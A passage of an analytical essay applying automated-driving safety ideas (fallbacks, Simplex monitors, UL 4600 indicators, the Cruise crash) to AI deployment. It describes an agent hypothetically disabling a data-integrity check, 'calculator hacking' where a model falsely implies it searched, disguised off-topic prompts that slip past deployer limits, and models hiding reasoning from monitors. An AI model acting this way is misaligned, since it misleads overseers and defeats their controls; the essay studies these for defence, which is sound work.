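The automatic manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which EU law defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. It can leave the stopped state only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

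The best place for a vehicle to stop varies. ISO (2024) distinguishes a stop in the traffic lane from a stop on the shoulder. Draft guidance to the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, adds leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space. The UN requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a safer state, but not how it gets there or where it stops.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the definition of "minimal risk condition" does not require the remaining risk to be minimal. The UN rules use a more accurate term, "mitigated risk condition".

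Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Deep in the Weeds of the Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) distinguishes the state a vehicle can attain from the state people should expect of it. For example, a truck may be mechanically able to reach an empty shoulder but have an automated system that cannot plan the lane change. The truck can then attain only a stop in its lane, even though people should expect it to stop on the shoulder. Without this distinction, a manufacturer could present a poor fallback as the best that circumstances allowed.

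*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) draws on incident reports from cities to argue that slowing or stopping reduces the immediate risk of a crash but does not guarantee that a vehicle fits safely into traffic. For example, a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station has reached a minimal risk condition but blocks the fire engines.

### A monitor, a backup and enough time

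The Simplex architecture is a general design for reaching a safe state when nobody can fully verify the main system. As *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it, a complex primary controller normally runs the system. If a monitor detects that the system is about to violate a safety limit, a decision module switches control to a backup controller that can keep the system safe. In a car, the primary controller might be a neural network that plans the whole journey, and the backup might be a short program that brakes in the lane.

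The backup only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the primary controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to the design because it means the backup can be simple enough to verify. The paper also describes shielding, in which software rejects or alters individual unsafe actions while the primary controller stays in control.

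The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the backup. If the monitor switches only after the system crosses a safety limit, the backup is too late to prevent the crossing. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that designers therefore define a recovery region inside the safe region, containing the states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The monitor switches to the backup at the edge of the recovery region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes how designers commonly shrink this region by the furthest the system could move between two checks, because the monitor checks only at intervals.

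A car approaching a fog bank shows how this works. If it must stop before the fog, the backup has to take over at a distance of at least

*D* = *v*(*τ* + Δ*t*) + *v*² / 2*b*

where *v* is the speed, Δ*t* the time between checks, *τ* the delay before the brakes act and *b* the deceleration. At 90 km/h, with checks every 0.1 seconds, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², *D* is about 93 metres. If the car can detect fog only 60 metres ahead, then it would enter the fog before stopping, even with a perfect backup. It would have to drive no faster than about 70 km/h wherever fog might appear. The range of the monitor therefore limits what the primary controller can safely do, even in clear weather.

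A fallback that works in theory may also fail in a particular place. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) requires a handover to finish within a time limit and add no new hazard. It proposes measuring the gap between the fallback a manufacturer designed and the one a vehicle can achieve in a given scene, where the shoulder may be blocked or the sun may blind a camera. For each fallback, the manufacturer would record when the system detected the problem, when it started the manoeuvre, and when and where the vehicle stopped.

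### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street during a manoeuvre meant to make the vehicle safer. Koopman reconstructed the crash from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both vehicles accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, where a woman was crossing against the signal. She cleared the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic blocked her and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

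| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane; immediate braking would avoid any contact |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h; its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
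| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip puts the system into a degraded mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h. It could have continued for up to 30 metres if the wheel slip hadn't interrupted the manoeuvre. The system still had not recognised that anyone was trapped, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

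Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software used the type and severity of a collision to determine whether the car stayed in place or left the traffic lane. It wrongly pulled the car over because it had classified the crash as a side impact. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so Koopman treats the crash as a case of functional insufficiency, the subject of ISO 21448.

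In a Simplex design, a verified backup offers little protection if the information used to select it is wrong. The robotaxi's decision about the fallback depended on the same faulty picture of its surroundings that had contributed to the crash. It had lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away and then acted as though she were gone.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move so quickly because robotaxis had been stopping in the road and blocking traffic, for which the company faced intense criticism. He argues that after a collision a car should stay still until it has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath it, and that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified. The staff connected only a few seconds after the car began to move.

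The EU regulation might not have prevented the same mistake. It requires a vehicle to aim to stop after a crash and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. If the robotaxi's first stop counted as the minimal risk condition, the vehicle would not have been allowed to move again without a check. But if it was only an interim stop on the way to a better place at the kerb, the regulation might have permitted the pull-over.

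Cruise's account to the authorities made matters worse. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2023) wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw the next day ended at the first stop and that Cruise did not disclose the later movement. The DMV learned of the movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. According to Cruise, a law firm's review for the company found that staff had played or tried to play the full video for officials but had not pointed out the dragging aloud, and that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive.

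The written record is clearer. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, required reports to describe events after the crash as well as before it. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), Cruise's first report left out the dragging, and a second report, ten days after the crash, did not correct the omission. Koopman notes that more than 100 people at Cruise, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging by the time the company was briefing regulators.

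On 24 October the state suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited both the safety of the vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles and issued an update that would have kept the car stationary in the same situation. The chief executive resigned and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

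The 2026 UN rules require manufacturers to report when a vehicle needs to reach a mitigated risk condition but fails to. SAE's *ADS* (2026), which proposed revising this item two months before the vote, explains that the text does not require a report under this heading when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or has conflicts with other road users on the way there. The regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place.

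On that reading, a car that stops on a railway crossing has completed its fallback. Cruise's robotaxi eventually came to a stable stop too, so the dragging might not have counted as a failed fallback, although the crash would presumably have had to be reported as a collision. An AI developer that copied this rule would count how often its fallbacks ran but could miss the harm they caused.

### What a general-purpose model has instead of an ODD

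Developers offer frontier models for writing, programming, medical questions and uses that nobody has thought of yet. In ISO's levels of driving automation, only Level 5 has an unlimited operational design domain, and at that level the system also performs the fallback. A chatbot usually combines Level 5's unlimited domain with Level 2's human fallback, because the user can ask about anything and has to notice when the answer is wrong.

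Limits are easier to set on a particular product than on the model inside it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) defines an AI system as one or more models, an interface, and the configuration that connects them and any other components. The same model can be used in a homework helper and in an agent that manages servers, and each product can have its own limits. Developers and deployers use four kinds of limits.

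| Limit | Example | Can the system detect that it has crossed the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | No help with fraud | Partly. A classifier can judge the text, but the text may not reveal the user's purpose |
| Access tier | Only vetted researchers may use a biology feature | Yes for the account, but not for who is typing or what they do with the answer |
| Tool permission | An agent may read a customer database but not change it | Yes. Ordinary software can check each request before it runs |
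| Deployer restriction | An assistant handles only medical appointments | Unreliably, if the restriction is only an instruction to the model |

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 20 open-weight models kept to a deployer's restrictions in 21 narrow roles. The instructions for each role listed what the model should handle, what it should refuse, and a safe reply for anything out of scope. On average, the models failed to refuse 12% of plainly off-topic questions. The failure rate rose to 71% when another model had rewritten those questions to resemble the assistant's normal work.

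Lei and colleagues combine acceptance and refusal into one score, 2*AR*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the share of legitimate requests a model accepts and *R* is its refusal rate, averaged over plain and disguised off-topic questions. The largest Qwen-3 model scored 78%, one of the best results in English, but refused only 29% of the disguised questions. A Mistral model refused 76% of them but also turned away 27% of legitimate requests. Choosing between these models would be like choosing between a car that often drives into fog and one that often stops on clear days.

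The off-topic questions were harmless exam questions, so these failures do not show that the same models would help with something dangerous. Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers any forbidden question has lost control, but a model may refuse harmless questions less reliably than dangerous ones. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Restating the policy improved one model's refusals by 41%, so the weakness seems to come partly from how deployers give their instructions.

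A more basic difficulty is that these models have no separate sensor to detect when they are outside their operating limits. A car can measure rain without relying on its route planner. A model with a written restriction has to identify the restriction, the task and any attempt to disguise the task from the same text. A second model can act as a monitor, but it relies on that text too, so the same wording may cause it to make the same error.

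Tool permissions avoid much of this problem because software outside the model can enforce them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, concludes that reliability depends critically on the control system around the model, especially as the agent gets closer to being able to change things. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for data centres that is close to shielding. A language model translates an operator's goals into structured settings, and fixed rules check those settings before they take effect.

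Permissions limit which kinds of action an agent can take, but they don't check whether a permitted action is correct. An agent with permission to update customer addresses can replace every address with a wrong one, and each command will pass the permission check. A deployer can also limit the number of changes, such as allowing no more than 100 without approval, but someone still has to decide how many changes indicate trouble.

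### Fallbacks for models and agents

Refusal is the simplest fallback. It works well when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a weapon. But in the conversations about suicide that the previous section described, a refusal alone could leave a person in danger without help.

A developer can also route a conversation to another model, as OpenAI announced in September 2025 for sensitive conversations. This may give better answers, but Simplex requires a simple, verified backup, and the second model is another complex system that nobody has verified. A fixed message written by clinicians would be closer to a trusted backup, although it would be less useful to many people.

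Asking a human corresponds to Level 3 and has the same weakness, since the person may be absent or slow to understand the situation. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, asked for confirmation before important actions. On sensitive sites such as email, it also paused if the user became inactive or left the page, much as a car might respond to an inattentive driver. ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature instead brings in someone other than the user.

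Pausing an agent preserves its work for someone to inspect. Revoking a tool is narrower, since the agent can continue with tasks that don't need that tool. Both can take effect within seconds if the controls are outside the model. Either can also interrupt a task at a bad moment, and an agent that has lost a tool may look for another way to finish the task.

The remaining options affect all users at once. A developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It can also withdraw the service, as xAI did temporarily in July 2025 when it switched off its chatbot Grok's replies on the social network X after it made antisemitic posts. Withdrawal stops further harm from the product, but businesses may depend on it. For example, a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages needs another way to sort them before the developer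 can safely switch the model off.

### When stopping is not safe: a database migration

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to convert 10 million customer records to a new format overnight. The shop's current software reads only the old format, and its replacement reads only the new one. The shop closes at 1:00 and must reopen at 5:00. The agent converts 50,000 records a minute, so the job should take until 4:20.

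At 2:40, with half the records converted, a monitor detects that the agent has tried to turn off a check that rejects damaged records. Pausing the agent is the obvious fallback and would prevent further damage, but it would leave a database that neither version of the software can fully read. If nobody acts, the shop can't reopen. Refusing further work or revoking the agent's access would leave the database in the same state, and replacing the agent with an earlier model would not repair any records.

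The shop has a backup in the Simplex sense. It copied the database at 1:00, and an engineer has tested a simple script that restores the copy in 90 minutes. No orders have arrived since, so restoring it loses nothing. If the engineer on call needs 15 minutes to respond and decide, the restoration can begin at 2:55 and finish at 4:25.

The alarm has to come by 3:15 to leave 15 minutes for the engineer and 90 for the restoration before reopening at 5:00. If it came at 3:50, the restoration would not end until 5:35. The agent would have converted 8.5 million records by 3:50, and another tested script could convert the remaining 1.5 million in half an hour and finish at 4:35. Using that script would be safe only if the records already converted are correct, which the alarm has put in doubt. The engineer would probably have to choose between reopening late and risking corrupted records.

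In a better plan, the shop's engineers could release software that reads both formats before the migration, so that the agent could stop after any batch and the shop could still open. They could also have the database apply each batch as a unit, so that an interruption cancels the whole batch and leaves no record half changed. Finally, they could deny the agent permission to delete the copy or alter the checks. These precautions take time, and some would be unnecessary with a perfectly reliable agent, but they make it safe to pause the agent.

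### Which deployments could have a limit and a safe state

Operating limits and fallback are best suited to products with a narrow task, where software outside the model can check the limits and the actions are easy to undo. An assistant that looks up orders and passes everything else to staff could qualify, if it can reach only the logged-in customer's records. It may still answer some off-topic questions, but it cannot act outside its permissions. A coding agent that works on a separate copy of a program also has a clear safe state, because its owner can discard the copy.

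Agents that change live systems could qualify for particular tasks, as the migration example suggests. For each task, the deployer would have to identify the points where the agent can safely stop, test a way back to safety from every other point, and work out how long that takes. Agents that send emails or make payments are harder to include because nobody can reliably take back a message or a transfer. The check has to come before each such action, and the safe state is the state before the agent acts.

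General chat products have no comparable boundary. Their developers can define forbidden content and measure how often the safeguards miss it, but they cannot list the conditions under which the model's answers are reliable. In some conversations, such as those with a person in crisis, continuing and stopping are both risky. Limits are even harder to enforce on models with downloadable weights, because anyone who runs a copy can remove the monitor and the fallback. A business that builds a narrow product on such a model could still add its own.

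## Safety performance indicators: testing safety claims against field data

A fallback can pass every test and still fail too often on the road. A manufacturer that relies on one claims in its safety case that such failures are rare, but that claim may be based on a wrong assumption. UL 4600 requires manufacturers to use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to check such claims against data from vehicles in use.

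### What makes a number an SPI

A safety performance indicator (SPI) under UL 4600 consists of a metric based on real measurements, a threshold to compare it with, and the safety case claim that this comparison tests. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) proposed this definition because the earlier one was so general that people tended to apply the term to numbers with little bearing on safety.

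The metric has to be something the manufacturer measures, such as collisions per million kilometres or mistakes per thousand repairs, rather than a failure rate calculated from the design. The threshold specifies how much error the rest of the design can tolerate. For example, if one camera misses 1% of the objects in front of it, the car may still be safe because other sensors detect them. The manufacturer then ties the metric and threshold to a particular claim, so that everyone knows in advance what a bad result would contradict.

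A metric that has no threshold, or isn't tied to a claim in the safety case, is only a key performance indicator. Koopman and Kane give the example of how smoothly a car takes corners. Passengers care about this, and clumsy control may or may not be associated with more crashes. Unless the safety case contains a claim that depends on smooth cornering, the metric cannot show that any part of the safety case is wrong.

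If an indicator crosses its threshold, the safety claim is false. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that staying within the threshold does not prove the claim true, because an indicator usually catches only some of the ways a claim can fail. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car reliably detects pedestrians, and its indicator counts the people whom the laser scanner registered but the camera missed. Too many such cases refute the claim, but if both sensors miss the same person, the indicator records nothing and the claim still appears to hold.

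SPIs also differ from in-vehicle monitors that trigger a fallback. Koopman and Kane describe a safety case that allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may fall within that rate, and there may be nothing for the car to do about it. Only fleet-wide data can show whether there have been too many incidents.

### Warnings before harm

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as unexpected activations of an emergency system. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. A manufacturer that used only those would learn that a claim was false only after people got hurt.

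A leading metric is useful only if it predicts harm. The standard therefore highly recommends that manufacturers compare the predictions from leading metrics with later results from lagging metrics, and adjust the leading metrics accordingly. If hard braking falls by half across a fleet but collisions do not fall, hard braking was probably a poor predictor of them.

This comparison is much harder for a chatbot, because developers rarely learn what users do with its answers. They can collect plenty of leading indicators, such as answers that break their rules, but they have little data on which of those answers result in harm.

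### From definition to response

Ratiu and colleagues summarise Chapter 16 of UL 4600, which covers the whole process. A manufacturer must include SPIs in its safety case (clause 16.1.1) and define them properly (16.2.1 to 16.2.5). It must then collect the metric data, record every crossed threshold (16.3.1), and use this information to improve the vehicle (16.3.2). Under clause 16.3.3, the manufacturer uses other field data to check and improve the SPIs themselves. For example, a rise in passengers' complaints about late braking might point to a problem that no SPI covers.

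According to Ratiu and colleagues, when field data cross a threshold, engineers must look for the root cause and reassess the risk before improving the vehicle. A larger fleet leaves them less time, since a thousand cars accumulate dangerous miles faster than ten. In the meantime, the manufacturer can lower speeds, keep the vehicles away from certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

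Other chapters of the standard require manufacturers to record which version of the system produced the data and to reconsider the SPIs whenever they update the software. AI developers would need to do the same, because they often adjust a model's instructions and filters after release.

### Six failures in two million miles

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its vehicles fail to complete a fallback at most once per million miles. After two million miles, the fleet has had six such failures. If the true rate were exactly one per million, the expected number would be two. If the failures are independent and the rate is constant, their number *X* follows a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and the probability of six or more is

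*P*(*X* ≥ 6) = 1 − e⁻² (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017

A result this bad would therefore occur only about 1.7% of the time if the claim were barely true, and less often if the vehicles were better than claimed, so it is strong evidence against the claim.

The manufacturer should have chosen the threshold before it saw the data. The table gives the chance of crossing several possible thresholds, both when the real failure rate equals the maximum the claim allows and when it is twice that.

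| Threshold: failures in two million miles | Chance of crossing it at one failure per million miles | Chance of crossing it at two per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 76% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 57% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 21% |

Three failures exceed the claimed rate, but a manufacturer that used three as its threshold would reject a true claim about a third of the time. With a threshold of six, it would rarely reject a true claim, but it would miss a doubled failure rate almost four times out of five. Crossing the threshold is therefore strong evidence against a claim about a rate, but doesn't strictly disprove it. A fleet may also stay below the threshold only because it hasn't driven far enough.

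The Poisson model can also leave out the most useful information, such as when and where the failures happened. If all six failures happened in one snowstorm, they were not independent, and the engineers should examine how the fallback works in snow rather than debate the average rate. If five of them happened in the 200,000 miles after a software update, the chance of that at the claimed rate would be about two in a million. The manufacturer can notice this only if it recorded the software version.

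### Rising risk without accidents

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, add a way to estimate how much the risk has changed. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway with a camera and a neural network. One safeguard disengages the network when it can no longer be trusted. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests, which gives an estimated reliability of 75%. In service, it then worked in 6 of 10 cases. Denney and Pai combine the two records with Bayes' theorem, which here amounts to adding them together:

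(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

They feed this, along with a higher estimate of how often something obscures the runway markings, into a model of how several safeguards work together. The estimated chance that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 taxi operations, which is still in the same broad risk category. If operators also let the aircraft stray further before emergency braking starts, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000 and the aircraft misses its safety target, even if none has ever left the runway.

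Denney and Pai describe "practical drift", in which people relax one safeguard after another to improve service and, seeing no accidents, conclude that each change was harmless. AI developers face a similar temptation. Users complain about needless refusals, so a developer may loosen a filter slightly, see no obvious harm and loosen it again.

A short record can also easily mislead. In Denney and Pai's illustrative example, the safeguard's threshold is two failures in ten operations. A safeguard exactly as reliable as in the tests would exceed that threshold in 47% of batches of ten.

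### When the indicators miss something

Ratiu and colleagues, who work at Volkswagen companies and two German universities, found eleven ways the reasoning behind SPIs could fail. Most concern coverage, predictive power or time. A safety case is so large that engineers can attach indicators to only some of its claims. Nobody can guarantee in advance that the leading indicators will predict losses. Even if they do, the engineers may not find the cause and respond before someone gets hurt.

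They therefore propose eight "meta-SPIs", which measure how well the indicators themselves are working. One flags any loss that occurred without a lower-level indicator first crossing its threshold. Another detects when an indicator crosses its threshold again before engineers have finished analysing the previous crossing, which means the safety team can't keep up. Others flag violations whose cause nobody can find, and violations that continue after the manufacturer has responded.

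These distinctions affect what a developer should repair. If the family's account of the Raine case is right, OpenAI's systems detected the danger but the response was inadequate, so adding more detectors would not have fixed the problem.

The meta-SPI for unforeseen losses works only after a loss has occurred. The proposal is a checklist of what could go wrong, and Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tried it on a real safety case.

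### Which claims about models could carry an SPI

AI developers make safety claims in safety cases, safety frameworks (their published policies for managing severe risks) and system cards (the reports that accompany new models). Some of these claims would be much easier to test in the field than others.

Safety cases for frontier models often claim that a model cannot do something. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this claim: the model "cannot perform X harmful capability". One confirmed success would refute such a claim, so an SPI for it would have a threshold of zero. But anyone who used a model to help build a weapon would try to hide it, so a month without a confirmed success would be almost no evidence that the claim is true. These claims need deliberate testing more than they need an SPI.

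Lee and colleagues also point out that a developer may update its model without telling the businesses that build products on it. A business's safety case then describes a system that its customers no longer use. An SPI could alert the business to the change in behaviour, but only after customers had experienced it.

Safety frameworks contain claims about safeguards, such as filters against misuse, and a developer could measure how often these safeguards fail. So far the commitments are vague. According to *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links its capability levels to safety cases and to updates after release, while version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy relies on risk reports. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a Google DeepMind version that allowed changes to safety cases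 "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It gave the monitoring of safeguards a score of 23% and called for more detail on what would make an update necessary, which an SPI would provide.

The claims in system cards are the most promising ones to check against field data. System cards often report how frequently a model breaks a rule in testing, and the developer can measure the same rate in real conversations.

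### What developers already measure

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates for other risks besides suicide. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that the company's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

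These numbers describe the users. For the model's mistakes in real traffic, OpenAI published only relative changes. Responses that fell short of its rules had decreased by an estimated 65% in difficult mental-health conversations and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. A 65% reduction could mean a change from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so nobody outside the company could compare the result with a threshold. The standard for a good answer is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

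In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million whole conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

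The model had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. Signs of actual distortion, such as the user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to report it.

The study found moderate or severe problems in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. If more programmers joined, the overall rate would fall even though nobody was safer, so a developer should set separate SPI thresholds for different kinds of use. Users also gave a thumbs-up to problematic conversations more often than to others, so a developer that used approval ratings as a safety indicator would count some serious failures as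 successes.

The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. That is good enough to find patterns, but an SPI that counted only severe cases would be sensitive to one-level errors, because "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart.

OpenAI's later work comes closer to testing claims. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed its last answer from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. A third model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers to forecast how often each would occur in use. After the release, the researchers used the same method to count misbehaviour in real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

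OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was in "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

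The forecasts were most useful where the rate of misbehaviour changed substantially. Over all 20 categories, they did no better on average than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. But they were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

The measured rate of hateful content rose from 17.8 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4, while the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1. If OpenAI had claimed that the rate would stay below 30, the forecast would have supported the claim, but the measurements from the second and third weeks after release would have refuted it.

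OpenAI published no such limit, so under Koopman and Kane's definition these rates are performance indicators but not SPIs. One prediction in the study comes very close to being an SPI, because it has a metric, a threshold and a claim. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new type of misaligned behaviour in more than about 0.003% of answers. A type that common should appear about 20 times in their sample of about 700,000 answers, and they set the limit at 10. The audit found no new type, but the test assumes that the audit would detect any type that appears at least 10 times, and the researchers had only one earlier case on which to check that assumption.

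### Five draft indicators

The table shows how developers could turn measurements like these into SPIs. The threshold for self-harm comes from OpenAI's published rates, which ranged from 3.7 to 5.6 per 100,000 answers across four models. The other thresholds are only illustrations.

| Claim | Metric | Threshold | Data source | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model rarely writes self-harm content that its developer forbids | Forbidden answers per 100,000 | More than 6 | Random sample of 700,000 answers after each release | Route at-risk conversations to the previous model and look for the cause |
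| Forecasts are accurate enough to support release decisions | Measured rate divided by forecast rate, or the reverse | More than 5 in any category | The same sample | Stop relying on forecasts in that category and review the release |
| The misuse filter catches nearly all requests for help with weapons | Share of staged requests that the filter misses | More than 2% | Requests that testers send through ordinary accounts | Hold doubtful answers for review and retrain the filter |
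| The agent does not try to get around its controls | Confirmed attempts per 10,000 tasks | More than 1 | Tool logs that the agent cannot alter | Withdraw the tool and require human approval |
| The indicators give warning of serious harm | Serious harms that no indicator preceded | Any | Complaints, lawsuits and reports from clinicians | Add an indicator and search past data for similar cases |

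Calculator hacking would have crossed the threshold for forecasts, because its measured rate was about 21 times the predicted rate. The final row is a meta-SPI of the kind Ratiu and colleagues propose.

The self-harm threshold is statistically sound, because a model as good as GPT-5.4 would produce about 26 forbidden answers in the sample and would almost never exceed the limit of 42 by chance. But the threshold is based on past performance, so meeting it can show only that a new model is no worse than its predecessors. Someone still has to decide whether six such answers per 100,000 is acceptable, and it may not be with hundreds of millions of users.

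The same indicator would also miss cases where a model's answer contains nothing forbidden but the model fails to detect that the user is in trouble. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested six models on conversations in which users revealed distress in ordinary requests about work, study or personal advice. Two Claude models met support workers' standards in 68% to 97% of conversations when the signs appeared close together, but in only 59% to 87% when they were spread out. The gap was larger for the other four models. A classifier based on explicit statements of distress could miss the same users, and the SPI would then exclude the conversations that most needed checking.

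An indicator of attempts to evade controls can mislead if it relies on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on reading this reasoning, and that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions. The indicator could then improve because the model had stopped writing its plans down. Tool logs are more reliable evidence because they record what the agent did.

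### Privacy and the missing conversations

People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and marriages, so a developer that measures failures thoroughly also intrudes on its users' privacy. Anthropic addresses this with Clio, the system used in the study by Sharma and colleagues. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then writes a description of each group. Analysts see the descriptions instead of the conversations.

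Clio protects privacy in four steps. The model leaves private details out of each summary, the software discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, the model leaves private details out of the group descriptions, and a final check removes any group whose description still contains private details. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio sorted 94% into the correct category. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which makes this kind of monitoring affordable.

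However, the protections make Clio less useful for safety. Because it discards small groups, it misses rare events, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that employees have no access to raw conversations when it uses Clio for general insights. That promise would be hard to keep in a safety investigation, where someone may need to read a conversation to find out what went wrong.

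With this access, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also exposed errors in the company's filters. The filters wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

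Developers also exclude many conversations altogether. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Anthropic's consumer study excluded business customers, and even its safety investigations omit some organisations whose contracts forbid storing their data. The excluded conversations probably differ from the rest, since someone with an embarrassing or dangerous question has good reason to choose a temporary chat. An SPI based on the remaining traffic can refute a claim about the product, but it provides little evidence that the claim holds for the users whom the developer left out.

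An SPI has a privacy advantage because it needs only two numbers, the number of failures and the amount of use. A hospital that won't share its conversations could run the developer's counting software on its own servers and send back the totals. If the totals crossed a threshold, the developer would still need examples to find the cause, but it could ask for a few, with consent, instead of storing every conversation.

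Outsiders face more severe restrictions. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about frontier models is often available only to the companies that built them. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from users who agreed to publication in exchange for free access to a chatbot. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would behave better. An outside researcher could use such data to catch a large discrepancy in a developer's figures, but not to check whether a rate was 5 or 7 per 100,000.

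### A critique of frontier safety cases

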